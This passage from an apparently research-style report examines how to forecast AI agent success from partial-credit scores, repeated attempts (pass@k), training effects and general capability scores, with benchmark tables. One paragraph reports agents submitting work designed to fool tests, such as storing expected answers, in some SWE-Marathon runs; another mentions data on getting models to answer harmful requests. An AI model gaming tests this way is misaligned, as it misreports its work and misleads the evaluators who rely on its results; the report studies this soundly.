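With the uninformative message, the newer model reached the key checkpoint, seeing the value, far more often than the older Gemini 2.5 Flash, but it finished the task less often. Across all conditions, Gemini 2.5 Flash finished 97.6% of the runs in which it saw the value. The newer model saw the value in 98.9% of runs, so a forecaster who assumed it would be just as reliable afterwards could reasonably have predicted a completion rate of about 97%, but the actual rate was 44%.

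The forecast fails because it assumes that the later steps are as easy for the new model as for the old one. The researchers didn't establish why those steps were harder for the new model. They used the same settings for both, including a limit of 1,024 tokens per response, and a harness that suited one model may have hindered the other. The result concerns two models on one artificial task, but it is a direct counterexample to the idea that progress at a checkpoint must bring progress at the end. The message that helped the old model didn't help the new one, so even a correct, experimentally confirmed explanation of why one model fails may not apply to its successor.

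### Two scores on OSWorld 2.0

*OSWorld 2.0* (Yuan and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on 108 ordinary computer jobs, such as filing an expense claim using a banking site, an inbox and a folder of receipts. The median job takes a person about 1.6 hours. The jobs have an average of 27 checkpoints each, which evaluators apply to the final state of the computer, so the agent can do the work in any order. The main score counts only the jobs on which an agent meets every requirement. When the benchmark launched in June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had the highest main score, 20.6%.

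OpenAI later reported 72.6% for GPT-6 Astra. This is a partial score, so the right comparison is with Opus 4.8's partial score of 54.8%, not with the fifth of jobs it finished. That makes the gain about 18 points rather than 52. Even this comparison is imperfect, because *RSIAgent* (Zhu, Fan and colleagues, 2026) lists Astra's score under a later, offline version of the benchmark with 82 tasks, while the Opus 4.8 figures come from the original 108.

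For several other models, both scores are available. The table combines figures compiled by Zhu and colleagues, mostly from developers' own reports, with those in *Qwen-CUA* (2026), which describes two computer-use models. The last column follows from the other two, because

partial score = share finished + (1 − share finished) × average credit on unfinished jobs.

| Model | Partial score | Jobs finished | Average credit on unfinished jobs |
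|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K2.6 | 22.1% | 4.6% | 18% |
| Qwen-CUA | 48.4% | 18.5% | 37% |
| Qwen-CUA-Max | 53.3% | 21.2% | 41% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 54.8% | 20.6% | 43% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 64.1% | 28.1% | 50% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 70.2% | 34.7% | 54% |

The order is almost the same on both scores. On "The Last Ones", most of the rise in the average came from runs that finished. Here, credit on unfinished jobs also rose, so the partial score contained information beyond the completion rate.

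Completion rises faster at higher partial scores, however. Between Kimi K2.6 and Opus 4.8, each extra point of partial score went with about half a point of completion. Extending that line to Opus 5's partial score of 70.2% would have predicted that it would finish about 28% of the jobs, but it finished 34.7%. Near the top of the table, each extra point of partial score goes with about one point of completion, which would put GPT-6 Astra at roughly 37%. That estimate is based on two neighbouring models with different harnesses and budgets, but it is a better guide to Astra's completion rate than its partial score of 72.6%.

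Averages over the whole benchmark also hide a difference between short and long jobs. Yuan and colleagues found that completion rates fell towards zero on the longest jobs while partial scores stayed high. The agents handled individual actions well but lost track of constraints, missed messages that arrived mid-job, and skipped checks. They spent less than 7% of their effort on finding and fixing their own errors. An agent with these weaknesses can still earn most of the credit on a long job, but it can't finish the job.

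The difference between the two scores is clearer on Agents' Last Exam, a collection of more than 1,000 professional tasks that, according to *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026), grades agents' output against hidden reference work. On a subset of 67 tasks, Kimi K3 had a partial score of 71.6% and finished 27 tasks, Claude Fable 5 scored 71.1% and finished 25, and Claude Opus 4.8 scored 64.0% but finished 29. Choosing among these models by partial score would have meant picking Kimi K3 over Opus 4.8, which finished more tasks, though the gaps are small enough to be due to chance.

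The choice of score also affects what developers can claim. Zhu and colleagues built RSIAgent, a system that lets open-weight models practise in a software environment and keep notes before attempting a task. They say it outperforms GPT-6 Astra on Agents' Last Exam, based on a partial score of 84.8% to Astra's 82.3%, but RSIAgent finished 34 of the 67 tasks and Astra finished 35.

### Pairwise ratings of freelance work

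Some work has no natural checkpoints. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) gave agents 240 projects that freelancers had already done for pay, in fields such as design, animation and architecture. Human evaluators judged whether a client would accept the result as at least as good as the freelancer's. At launch, the best agent, Manus, met this standard on six projects (2.5%) and the worst on two, so a ranking based on these successes is very unreliable.

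The researchers therefore also had evaluators compare the agents' results in pairs, and turned the comparisons into Elo ratings, which are used to rank chess players. The evaluators compared results on every project, including those that all the agents failed. Newer agents got steadily higher ratings, even though hardly any of the results were acceptable.

An Elo rating implies a probability of winning a comparison:

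P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((rating of B − rating of A) / 400))

The researchers set the rating of the freelancers' work at 1,000, and Manus scored about 510. The formula gives Manus about a 6% chance of beating the freelancer, somewhat above its acceptance rate of 2.5%. The chance would be 9% at a rating of 600, 24% at 800 and 50% at 1,000. Equal steps in the rating therefore raise the chance of winning by a little at first and by more later, just as equal steps in the logarithm of a success rate raise the rate itself.

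This makes Elo a plausible leading indicator, but the ratings alone are not enough to forecast acceptance. They don't show when an agent will reach 800, and the conversion assumes that a single number can describe an agent's chances on every project. An agent might win most comparisons with other agents because its files are neater, even if they are still unusable. To test the conversion, a forecaster would have to fix it in advance, apply it to a new agent's rating from comparisons with other agents, and count how many of that agent's projects evaluators accept.

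### How the scoring rule shapes the curve

The designer of a partial-credit score decides where the checkpoints go, how much each is worth and whether finishing earns a bonus. These choices can change which of two agents seems closer to success.

Suppose a task has ten checkpoints in a fixed order. The seventh is hard and the others are easy. Agent A misreads the instructions and passes no checkpoints in 40% of its runs, but finishes the task in the other 60%. Agent B always passes the first six checkpoints and fails at the seventh. If every checkpoint is worth the same, both agents average 60%, even though B never finishes the task.

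| Scoring rule | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| Ten equal checkpoints | 60% | 60% |
| Each of the first six split into two equal checkpoints | 60% | 75% |
| Half of all credit for the seventh checkpoint | 60% | 33% |
| Half of all credit reserved for finishing | 60% | 30% |
| End-to-end success | 60% | 0% |

Splitting the easy early work into more checkpoints would put B ahead of A. Giving the hard checkpoint extra weight, as in the example based on Irregular's step scores, puts A clearly ahead. Scores from individual runs would also distinguish the two, since A's would all be 0% or 100% and B's would all be 60%.

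The fourth rule is that of *TheAgentCompany* (Xu and colleagues, 2024), a benchmark set in a simulated software company:

score = ½ × (points earned / points available) + ½ × (1 if the task is complete, otherwise 0).

The bonus stops an agent from getting a high score by nearly finishing every task. An agent that earns nine of a task's ten points receives 45%, and one that earns all ten receives 100%. This is sensible for ranking agents by usefulness. But half of the score is the success rate, so the score jumps when agents begin to finish tasks, and a forecaster would do better to separate the two halves.

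Partial scores can also jump without a bonus. Zhu and colleagues followed three individual tasks through successive rounds of practice and found that removing one remaining obstacle could abruptly raise a score that had not risen while the agent's notes grew. Averaging over many tasks smooths out such jumps, but it does not help forecast a particular task.

Software tests provide ready-made partial credit, with similar problems. *SWE-Marathon* (Desai, Hu and colleagues, 2026) gave agents 20 projects that would take an expert 40 to 400 hours, such as writing a compiler. A project counts as solved only if it passes every required check, and no agent solved more than 30%. The paper also reports partial scores based on the share of tests passed, but labels them as diagnostic only. In one run, an agent saw that its compiler passed 778 of 780 visible tests, submitted it anyway and received zero.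 Its score of 99.7% doesn't show whether fixing the last two failures needed a small correction or a new design.

The share of tests passed also gives the most weight to whatever the developers tested most. One agent's language server, a program that analyzes code for a text editor, passed 42.8% of the main tests although several of its required functions barely worked. For projects with a user interface, the partial score is the average of the test results and a rating from an automated judge that uses the program in a browser, while the final score is the lower of the two. In one chat application, the server passed its tests, but users couldn't get past a registration window to reach the chat. If such a project had perfect test results and a browser rating of zero, it would be useless but still earn half the partial credit.

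Cheating can distort the ranking further. Desai and colleagues found that in 10.2% of runs the agent submitted work designed to fool the tests, for example by storing the expected answers. The rate was 26% for GPT-5.5 and 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.7. Their safeguards caught every case they identified and set the final score to zero, but the partial score can stay high because the faked work still passes other tests. Comparing the two models by partial credit could therefore favour the one that cheats more, and a forecaster would mistake the faked work for progress towards a working program.

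## Repeated attempts: does occasional success predict regular success?

Partial credit measures how far an agent gets in runs that fail. Evaluators can instead repeat a whole task many times and look for the rare run that succeeds. An agent that finishes a task once in 100 attempts is too unreliable for most uses, but it has shown that it can get past every obstacle in the task. If developers usually turn occasional successes into regular ones, a rare success is an early sign that regular success is coming. An ordinary test of ten or twenty runs would probably miss that rare success.

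### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

If an agent succeeds with probability p on each attempt, and the attempts are independent, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)^k.

An agent with a 1% success rate has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts, because 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63. It needs about 300 attempts to raise that chance to 95%.

Evaluators don't know p, and if they put the observed success rate into the formula, the result is too low on average. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, use an unbiased estimator that they credit to Chen and colleagues (2021). For n runs with c successes, it is

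pass@k ≈ 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. The fraction is the share of those choices that contain only failures. With 2 successes in 20 runs, there are 15,504 ways to choose five runs, and 8,568 of them contain no success, so the estimate of pass@5 is 45%. Putting the observed rate of 10% into the first formula would give 41%. The estimator works only for k up to n, and if there are no successes it gives zero for every k.

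If an agent succeeds on each attempt with probability p, the chance that all k attempts succeed is p^k, written pass^k. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (Milletarì and Kundu, 2026) explains that pass@k measures whether an agent can complete a task given retries, while pass^k measures whether its success is reproducible. An agent with a 90% success rate will almost certainly succeed at least once in 20 attempts, but it will succeed in all 20 only 12% of the time.

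*One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested models on 507 business tasks, such as changing a booking or processing a refund, with 20 attempts at each. Qwen3.8-27B had an average success rate of 52%. It completed 89% of the tasks at least once but only 11% every time, so its results varied between attempts on about 78% of the tasks. Claude Opus 5 averaged 66.5% and completed 48% of the tasks on all 20 attempts. If its chance of success had been 66.5% on every task, it would almost never have succeeded 20 times in a row. Its average therefore combines many tasks it completes reliably with others it usually fails.

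### Repeated attempts on many problems

Brown and colleagues tested repeated attempts at agent tasks on SWE-bench Lite, a set of real bug reports from software projects. Each attempt was a complete run in which the model explored and edited the code. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct fixed 15.9% of the bugs with one attempt per bug and 56% at least once with 250 attempts. The best system at the time fixed 43% with one attempt. On programming-contest problems, 10,000 attempts raised the share solved by Gemma-2B, a weaker model, from 0.02% to 7.1%. But the Pythia models, a family of small public models, solved none of the contest problems even with 10,000 attempts at each.

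Brown and colleagues also plotted the share of problems solved against the logarithm of the number of attempts. Within a model family, the curves had similar shapes but started at different points, as if the better models had been given more attempts. This suggests a way to convert pass@k into a forecast. If one attempt by the next model is worth ten by the current model, the next model's pass@1 should equal the current model's pass@10, and its pass@10 should equal the current model's pass@100. A forecaster would still have to guess this ratio, and the researchers compared only existing models.

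They found that a power law often described how the average success rate over a benchmark improves with more attempts, though it fitted some tasks poorly. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) noted that this is odd, because the chance of failing all k attempts on any single problem falls exponentially, much faster than a power law. That chance is (1 − p)^k, where p is the chance of success on one attempt.

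The explanation is that problems differ in difficulty. Suppose a benchmark's success rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The average chance that k attempts all fail is then

∫₀¹ (1 − p)^k dp = 1 / (k + 1).

After 9 attempts, 10% of the problems remain unsolved, and after 99 attempts, 1% remain. By comparison, a problem with a success rate of one half has a 0.2% chance of remaining unsolved after 9 attempts. The unsolved share falls slowly because the easy problems are soon solved, and those left after k attempts mostly have success rates below about 1/k.

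The researchers proved a general version of this. If the density of problems with a success rate p close to zero is C·p^(b−1), where C and b are positive constants, then for large k

−log(average pass@k) ≈ C·Γ(b)·k^(−b).

Γ is the gamma function, which extends factorials to numbers that aren't whole. In the even-spread example, C and b are both 1, so the right-hand side is 1/k. They also proved the converse, that under mild conditions, if the average follows a power law, the benchmark must contain a tail of very hard problems of this kind. They used data from Pythia models attempting mathematics problems and from efforts to get commercial models to answer harmful requests. Llama 3 8B did not follow the power law. Every harmful request eventually worked on it, so there was no tail of very resistant requests, and the average failure fell faster than a power law.

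### Forecasting rare successes from small samples

This result allows evaluators to estimate pass@k for far more attempts than they can afford. They make a moderate number of attempts at each problem, fit a distribution to the success rates, and calculate what larger numbers of attempts would achieve. If N attempts at a problem produce no success, they do not assume that its success rate is zero. The fitted distribution only has to put the right share of problems below about 1/N. (PassUntil, described earlier, deals with rare successes by continuing until one appears.)

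Schaeffer and colleagues tested the method on artificial data for which they knew the correct exponent b. The method's relative error was about a tenth of the error from extending the average curve. The simpler method would have needed 100 to 10,000 times as much compute to match that accuracy.

Such a forecast is weakest for problems with no successes, which matter most, because it depends on the assumed shape of the distribution. Suppose an agent fails all of 100 attempts at each of ten problems. With another 1,000 attempts per problem, it would solve about six of them if its true success rate on each is 0.1%, and none if the rate is zero. A rate of 0.1% would produce the same record of failures 37% of the time, so that record barely helps distinguish the two cases. Milletarì and Kundu cite work by Dewasurendra on the limits of estimating pass@k when k exceeds the number of attempts made.

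The method also predicts only how the same model would perform with more attempts. Applying it to the next model requires assuming that further training will raise the low success rates, and that few tasks with no observed successes will unexpectedly be solved.

### A dated test on FrontierMath

In October 2025, the research organisation Epoch AI used repeated attempts to estimate which problems were within reach of then-current models. Its FrontierMath benchmark contains difficult, mostly unpublished mathematics problems that typically take a specialist several hours. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) covers 290 private problems from the three easier tiers. GPT-5 attempted each problem 32 times.

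| Attempts per problem | Solved at least once | Gain from doubling the attempts (points) |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | – |
| 2 | 35% | 5.4 |
| 4 | 39% | 4.5 |
| 8 | 43% | 3.3 |
| 16 | 45% | 2.1 |
| 32 | 46% | 1.5 |

Because the gains were shrinking, Epoch AI guessed that GPT-5 would never get above 50%, however many attempts it made. To check, it gave GPT-5 another 100 attempts at each of ten unsolved problems, and none succeeded. Epoch AI acknowledged that these failures don't show whether a problem is impossible or just very hard. If a problem takes ten steps and the model gets each right half the time, it will succeed about once in 1,000 attempts, and has a 12% chance of succeeding at least once in 132 attempts.

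Epoch AI also counted runs it had collected from other models, and found that 165 of the 290 problems (57%) were solved in at least one run. Most of the models solved mostly the same problems. The main exception was ChatGPT Agent, the only model with web search, which solved 14 problems that no other model had. Epoch AI estimated that even with unlimited further runs, all these models together would solve less than 70% of the problems.

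This was a clear, dated statement about existing models, but it gave no rule for predicting when a later model would solve the problems regularly. Epoch AI had separately projected single-run accuracy of 70% for the first half of 2026 by extending the trend in that measure. The 57% made the projection more believable, since models had already solved most of the required problems at least once.

Scores for later models can't be compared directly with the October estimate, because Epoch AI has since corrected many of the problems. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-3 (v2)*, of the 300 problems in the three easier tiers, the June 2026 revision corrected 123 and removed 5. In October, Epoch AI had allowed for errors in 10% of problems. If the answer key is wrong, a model that correctly solves the problem gets a zero on every attempt, so the problem looks impossible. Some of the 125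 unsolved problems may have had wrong answer keys. The site Backlist notes in *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems* that the revision raised scores but left the models' ranking broadly the same.

Epoch AI also proposed a better test for the next generation of models: separating gains on the 165 problems that models had already solved from gains on the other 125. Gains on the solved problems would show that models had become more reliable, while gains on the rest would show that they could do something new. Even without this breakdown, a total score can sometimes show that a model solved new problems. A model that solved 80% of the same 290 problems, or 232, would have solved at least 67 that no earlier run had.

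FrontierMath resembles agent work in that the model reasons at length, runs Python code and decides what to try next. But in Epoch AI's set-up, no variables carry over from one piece of code to the next, and the model submits one answer at the end. It can't damage its environment or create problems it later has to fix. The results are therefore better evidence of whether a model can find a difficult idea than of whether it can keep a long project on course.

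### Whether training makes rare successes regular

Developers train reasoning models partly by reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model makes several attempts at a problem, a program checks the answers, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If every attempt fails, training has no success to reinforce. With 16 attempts per problem, a model with a 1% success rate has a 15% chance of at least one success. With a success rate of 1 in 10,000, the chance is 0.16%. Pass@k therefore also shows which problems this kind of training can use.

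Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* that reinforcement learning mostly makes existing successes more frequent. They compared models before and after training on mathematics, programming and questions about images. The trained models did better with one attempt, but the original models overtook them when both had tens or hundreds of attempts. On one mathematics test, an original model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percentage points more of the problems within 128 attempts than its trained version did. On a set of competition problems, the original model could also solve nearly every problem that the trained model could.

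Lucky guesses do not explain much of this. The researchers read the original model's reasoning on 25 school mathematics problems that it answered correctly less than 5% of the time, and found at least one sound solution for 24 of them. The results were similar in programming, where guessing is almost impossible because an answer has to pass all the tests.

If the researchers are right, the original model's pass@k is a leading indicator of the trained model's pass@1, at least for standard training. But it is more useful as an upper limit than as a forecast. They trained models with six different algorithms, and in every case pass@1 after training was more than 40 percentage points below the original model's pass@256. Expecting training to make every occasional success regular would therefore have greatly overestimated pass@1. In one experiment, pass@1 on the training problems rose from 26.1%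 to 42.5% while pass@256 fell, so the model lost some of its rare successes while others became common.

Yue and colleagues found that distillation, which trains a model on solutions written by a stronger one, did extend the range of problems the model could solve. A developer can therefore release a model that solves problems on which its predecessor's pass@k was zero, without the model discovering anything new itself. The experiments used fairly small open models on self-contained questions. The researchers suggest that longer training, or training in which an agent interacts with an environment over many turns, might produce new abilities.

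### A jump from zero

Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *RL Grokking Recipe*, report a case in which pass@k did not predict a model's later success. They built programming problems called DELTA, some of them based on an old computer game. They invented a new programming language for the game-based problems, so a model could not have seen solutions in its training data. On one type of problem, a model with 4 billion parameters had a pass@128 of 0% before training and solved every problem afterward.

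Ordinary training with a reward only for complete success made no progress. The researchers therefore first rewarded the model for the share of tests its program passed. This reward rose for about 100 steps and then levelled off, with almost no programs passing every test. They then continued training the same model but rewarded only complete success. For about 450 more steps, fewer than 1% of its programs passed every test. Then the success rate rose abruptly to nearly 100%.

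The original model may have been able to succeed occasionally despite its pass@128 of 0%. If its average success rate were 1 in 5,000, there would still be about an 8% chance of it failing all 128 attempts at every one of 100 test problems. This possibility makes little difference to a forecaster, because an evaluator would still have reported zero and the next version solved everything.

Occasional successes did precede regular ones, but only during training. If the success rate after the warm-up was 0.5%, for example, 128 attempts at a problem would have had about an even chance of producing at least one success. An evaluator with access to intermediate versions might therefore have had a warning, but one who tested only the starting and finished models would have seen a jump from no successes to regular ones.

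Partial credit did not identify which problems the model was about to master, either. On a harder type of problem, the share of tests passed also rose and levelled off, but the model never solved a problem completely. The choice of practice problems mattered too. Sun and colleagues tried two sets of about equal difficulty. Practice on recognising patterns led the model to master the original problems, which also involve patterns, while practice on comparing numbers did not. A forecaster would need to know what the developer plans to train on, as well as how the current model scores.

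*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) replies directly to Yue and colleagues. It agrees with them that standard training gets no signal from problems the model never solves, but argues that a curriculum, a planned sequence of training problems, can overcome this. It counts an ability as new if the trained model solves problems that it could not solve before training in the same large number of attempts. Together with DELTA, it suggests that the limit Yue and colleagues found comes from a common training method, not from reinforcement learning in general.

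McFadyen and colleagues at AISI compared successive released models, running each at least five times per task. They counted a task as within a model's reach if at least two runs solved it. Newer models had more tasks within reach on all six benchmarks analysed, and on five they also solved those tasks more regularly. Both gains were larger on harder problems in FrontierMath, hacking tasks and command-line tasks. The FrontierMath results rest on only 12 problems, which newer models may have seen in training. Researchers could test pass@k as a predictor by checking whether a model's successor made more progress on tasks the model had solved in one or two of five runs than on tasks it had never solved.

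### Token budgets, resubmission and feedback

A success rate also depends on how many tokens evaluators allow per attempt. In tests by McFadyen and colleagues, raising the limit from 1 million to 10 million tokens increased FrontierMath scores by about 12 percentage points on average. On SWE-Bench Pro, a set of software tasks for which evaluators already use large budgets, raising the limit from 16 million to 30 million added only 0.3 points.

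AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that about 8% of its shorter hacking tasks required at least 10 million tokens to solve, and that no model completed the network "The Last Ones" with a limit below 30 million. Repeated attempts can't reveal an ability if each attempt has too few tokens to show it. An evaluator who gave an agent 1,000 attempts at this network, with 10 million tokens each, would probably have recorded a pass@1000 of zero, even for a model that could finish with a larger budget.

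Newer models also gained more from large token budgets than older ones. AISI estimates that, 80% of the time, the best models can complete hacking tasks roughly 2 hours long with 2.5 million tokens and 14 hours long with 50 million. Keeping the token budget too small can therefore hide improvement between generations.

McFadyen and colleagues let models submit up to 999 answers in a run, and counted the run as a success if any of them was right. Compared with counting only the first answer, this raised scores by 6 points on FrontierMath, 14 on SWE-Bench Pro and 17 on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert knowledge. Telling the model whether each answer was correct helped most on Humanity's Last Exam, where further answers added 25 points with this feedback and 9 without it. Feedback had no clear effect on FrontierMath, where most unsuccessful runs ended because the model kept giving essentially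 the same answer.

They also compared one long run with ten shorter ones that shared the same total number of tokens.

| Benchmark | One long run | At least one success in ten shorter runs | Total tokens at which ten runs become better |
|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench (medical advice) | 50.1% | 78.4% | about 23,000 |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 41.7% | 60.6% | about 219,000 |
| TerminalBench (command-line tasks) | 65.7% | 72.0% | 5–10 million |
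| SWE-Bench Pro | 67.3% | 70.1% | 23–30 million |
| FrontierMath | 62.5% | 65.3% | 9–10 million |

Separate attempts helped most on the first two benchmarks, where the model only answers questions. They helped much less on the other three, where the model works in an environment that keeps its files and other changes from one action to the next. A fresh attempt there has to repeat all the early work. Suppose an agent needs 3 million tokens to explore a project and install its software, then 1 million for each try at the hard part. A single run with 10 million tokens allows seven tries, while ten runs with 1 million each never reach the hard part.

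On all five benchmarks, newer models gained less from separate attempts. On FrontierMath, the newest models did slightly better with one long run than with separate attempts, but 12 problems are too few for that difference to mean much. Agents increasingly correct mistakes and retry within a run, so the number of runs is becoming a poorer measure of how many tries they have had. If each run already contains many tries, a failed run is stronger evidence that the agent lacks the ability, and another run is less likely to help.

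### When no one can tell which attempt succeeded

Pass@k counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts works, but a user also needs to know which attempt worked. In formal mathematics, a program can check every proof, so the user can keep trying until one passes. Software tests can serve the same purpose. In Brown and colleagues' comparison on SWE-bench Lite, five attempts per bug with a DeepSeek model fixed 29.6% of the bugs for about $11 in total, while single attempts with Claude 3.5 Sonnet fixed 26.7% for $51. But they used the benchmark's own tests to identify the correct fixes, and someone who has just found a bug may not have a test for it.

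Without such a check, most of the benefit can disappear. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solved 82.9% of a set of mathematics problems at least once in 100 attempts, and 98.4% in 10,000. Brown and colleagues then tried to pick the right answers, either by using a second model to score them or by taking the most common one, which misses a correct answer that appears only once in 1,000 attempts. Over the same range, the best result rose only from 40.5% to 41.4%.

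Even a fairly good checker can accept more wrong results than correct ones when successes are rare. Suppose an agent succeeds 1% of the time, and the checker accepts every correct result and 5% of the wrong ones. Out of 10,000 attempts, it accepts 100 correct results and 495 wrong ones, so about five in six accepted results are wrong. If the agent succeeded half the time, about 95% of the results the same checker accepted would be correct. An agent's usable ability can therefore increase suddenly as its success rate rises, even though pass@100 was already high.

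McFadyen and colleagues found the same problem within single runs. When they gave models no feedback and counted only the first or last answer, success rates fell on most benchmarks. The fall was largest on HealthBench, where models sometimes gave a good answer and then replaced it with a worse one.

For agents that act on real systems, failed attempts can also do harm. Li and colleagues reset the company's records before each of their 20 attempts, which is necessary for a fair measurement but impossible in a real business. Many of the failed runs in their tests made valid changes to the records and ended without an error message. If an agent refunds the wrong customer, it will get a second attempt only if someone notices the mistake, and by then the first attempt will have changed the situation.

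## General capability scores: a 2025 forecast checked against 2026

Evaluators can measure partial credit or pass@k only by running the agent on the task they want to forecast. A general capability score comes from other tests, so it can exist for a model nobody has tried on that task, but forecasters need a rule for turning the score into a success rate. In February 2025, a group of researchers used such a rule to forecast agents' results on three benchmarks for January 2026, so its accuracy can now be checked.

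### A few components behind many tests

Models that do well on one test tend to do well on others. *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) measured how strong this tendency is across 77 public models, using common tests of knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and programming. It applied principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combinations of scores that account for most of the differences between models. The first component, roughly an average of all the tests, explained nearly 80% of the variation, and the top three explained about 97%.

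They then linked the components to a target task with an S-curve:

success rate ≈ 1 / (1 + e^−(β₁S₁ + β₂S₂ + β₃S₃ + α))

S₁ to S₃ are the model's scores on the three components, and the researchers fit β₁ to β₃ and α separately for each target task. Suppose a model succeeds 2% of the time and each new generation adds 1.5 to the sum inside the brackets. The next four generations would succeed 8%, 29%, 65% and 89% of the time.

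Training compute would be a simpler input, but some model families gain much more ability from the same compute than others. Within a family, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. The component scores also put models from all families on one scale, so each curve had many more points than in most earlier studies of emergence, which used a handful of model sizes.

The researchers tested the method on four tasks that Wei and colleagues had called emergent: three-digit subtraction, two-digit multiplication, unscrambling words and answering questions in Persian. They fitted the curves to weaker models and used them to predict how stronger ones would perform. For the arithmetic tasks, they had to lower the compute cutoff to a quarter of its usual value, because too many of the weaker models already solved the problems almost perfectly. The component scores predicted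 the stronger models' performance much better than compute did, often from models that scored only slightly above chance. The researchers published their formulas in May 2024, and the predictions held up when they checked them in September against 20 newer models, including the largest Llama 3.1.

The test on agents used two collections of tasks, AgentBench and AgentBoard, and held out the top tenth of the models. Curves fitted to the remaining models, which did much worse, accurately predicted the held-out scores, and the programming test had a large weight in both cases. But the held-out models were GPT-4 and Claude 2 on one benchmark and only GPT-4 on the other, so the evidence is three data points. Each predicted score was also an average over many tasks.

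### From a release date to a success rate

Ruan and colleagues can convert a model's scores on simple tests into a forecast for a harder one, but somebody has to build the model and test it first. Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) wanted to forecast agents that did not exist yet, so they added a step that predicts the general score from the calendar. Their general score was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website on which people compare two models' answers and pick the better one. The forecast uses two formulas:

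Elo ≈ a + b × (release date)

benchmark score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^−(g + h × Elo))

They fitted the straight line only to frontier models, meaning those that no earlier model had beaten. They fitted the S-curve to all the models, assuming that the best ones follow the same relationship as the rest.

Before using the method on agents, the researchers backtested it and five alternatives on 38 models and six tests of reasoning, knowledge and instruction-following. They fitted each method to the oldest models, predicted the scores of the next group, then added that group to the data and repeated the process. The table gives the root-mean-square error for frontier models on a scale from 0 to 1, so 0.095 means a typical miss of about 9.5 percentage points.

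| Intermediate score | Starting from release date | Starting from training compute |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.125 | 0.119 |
| Elo | 0.095 | 0.197 |
| First principal component | 0.082 | 0.105 |

The first principal component did best, but the researchers chose Elo for the agent forecasts because nearly every public frontier model had a rating. They measured the forecast errors on only a few frontier models, over test periods as short as two months. Adding Elo as an intermediate step made the forecasts from compute much worse, so an intermediate score does not always help.

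The improvement from 0.125 to 0.095 needs some explaining, because the two formulas combine into one. Putting the first into the second gives

benchmark score ≈ 1 / (1 + e^−(g + ha + hb × date)),

which is just another S-curve in the release date. Elo adds no information about the future model, whose rating is itself a guess from the date. What it adds is data for fitting the curve, since models that are not at the frontier can help to fix g and h. A forecaster who waits for a new model's actual rating has more to go on. In a separate backtest covering all the models, weak ones included, actual Elo ratings gave an error of 0.080 and release dates 0.146.

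### The forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues forecast results on SWE-bench Verified (software repairs), Cybench (hacking competitions) and RE-Bench (machine-learning research). SWE-bench Verified has 500 tasks, all from Python projects, and the agent's fix must pass tests that the agent can't see. RE-Bench has seven problems, scored so that the starting code gets 0 and the level set by human experts gets 1.

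The 2025 study made separate forecasts for simple and strong elicitation. The simple version used the study's own basic harness, which had a command line, Python and a file editor, and stopped each run at 50 messages or 2 million tokens. The strong version also included the best published results. At the time, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 33% on SWE-bench Verified in the simple harness and 62.2% in the best public one.

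Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* gives the best scores at the end of 2025. The closest match for simple elicitation on SWE-bench Verified is a test by the benchmark's developers, who say it runs every model in the same minimal loop with only a command line. Simon Willison, a software developer, published the February 2026 results on his blog, with Claude Opus 4.5 in first place.

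| Benchmark | Elicitation | Forecast | Result | Error of the forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | Strong | 87% | 80.9% | 6 points too high |
| SWE-bench Verified | Simple | 54% | 76.8% | 23 points too low |
| Cybench | Strong | 66% | 82% | 16 points too low |
| Cybench | Simple | 55% | No clear match | – |
| RE-Bench | Simple | 0.73 | 1.13 | 0.40 too low |

The missing Cybench result might be close to the forecast. TakeOverBench, a site that tracks benchmarks related to AI risk, lists Claude Sonnet 4.5 at 55% in September 2025. But it is unclear which harness produced that score, and stronger models came out before January.

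The RE-Bench result comes from Gemini 3 Pro on five of the seven problems. If the model had made no progress on the other two, its average would have been 0.81, above the forecast but below expert level. The elicitation may also have been stronger than in the data behind the forecast.

The root-mean-square error across the three percentage scores is about 16 points, compared with 9.5 in the backtest. A larger error was likely, since the forecasts were made almost a year ahead and covered agents instead of question-and-answer tests.

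The forecasts still beat the assumption that nothing would change. Around the start of 2025, the best scores were 71.7% on SWE-bench Verified, 35% on Cybench and 0.61 on RE-Bench. Predicting the same scores for a year later would have missed by 9 points, 47 points and 0.52. The formulas also did about as well as people on two of the benchmarks. In a survey of 421 forecasters that Epoch AI analysed, the median forecasts were 88% for SWE-bench Verified, 62% for Cybench and 1.1 for RE-Bench. People were almost exactly right about RE-Bench, though they were forecasting the best score under any elicitation. It is unknown whether Elo improved the agent forecasts, because Pimpale and colleagues made no forecast from the date alone for comparison.

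### Reasoning models and the shrinking elicitation gap

The forecast meant to be conservative had the largest error in percentage points. The two SWE-bench curves implied that strong elicitation would still add 33 points in January 2026. For Claude Opus 4.5, it added about 4 points, from 76.8% in the minimal loop to the best reported score of 80.9%.

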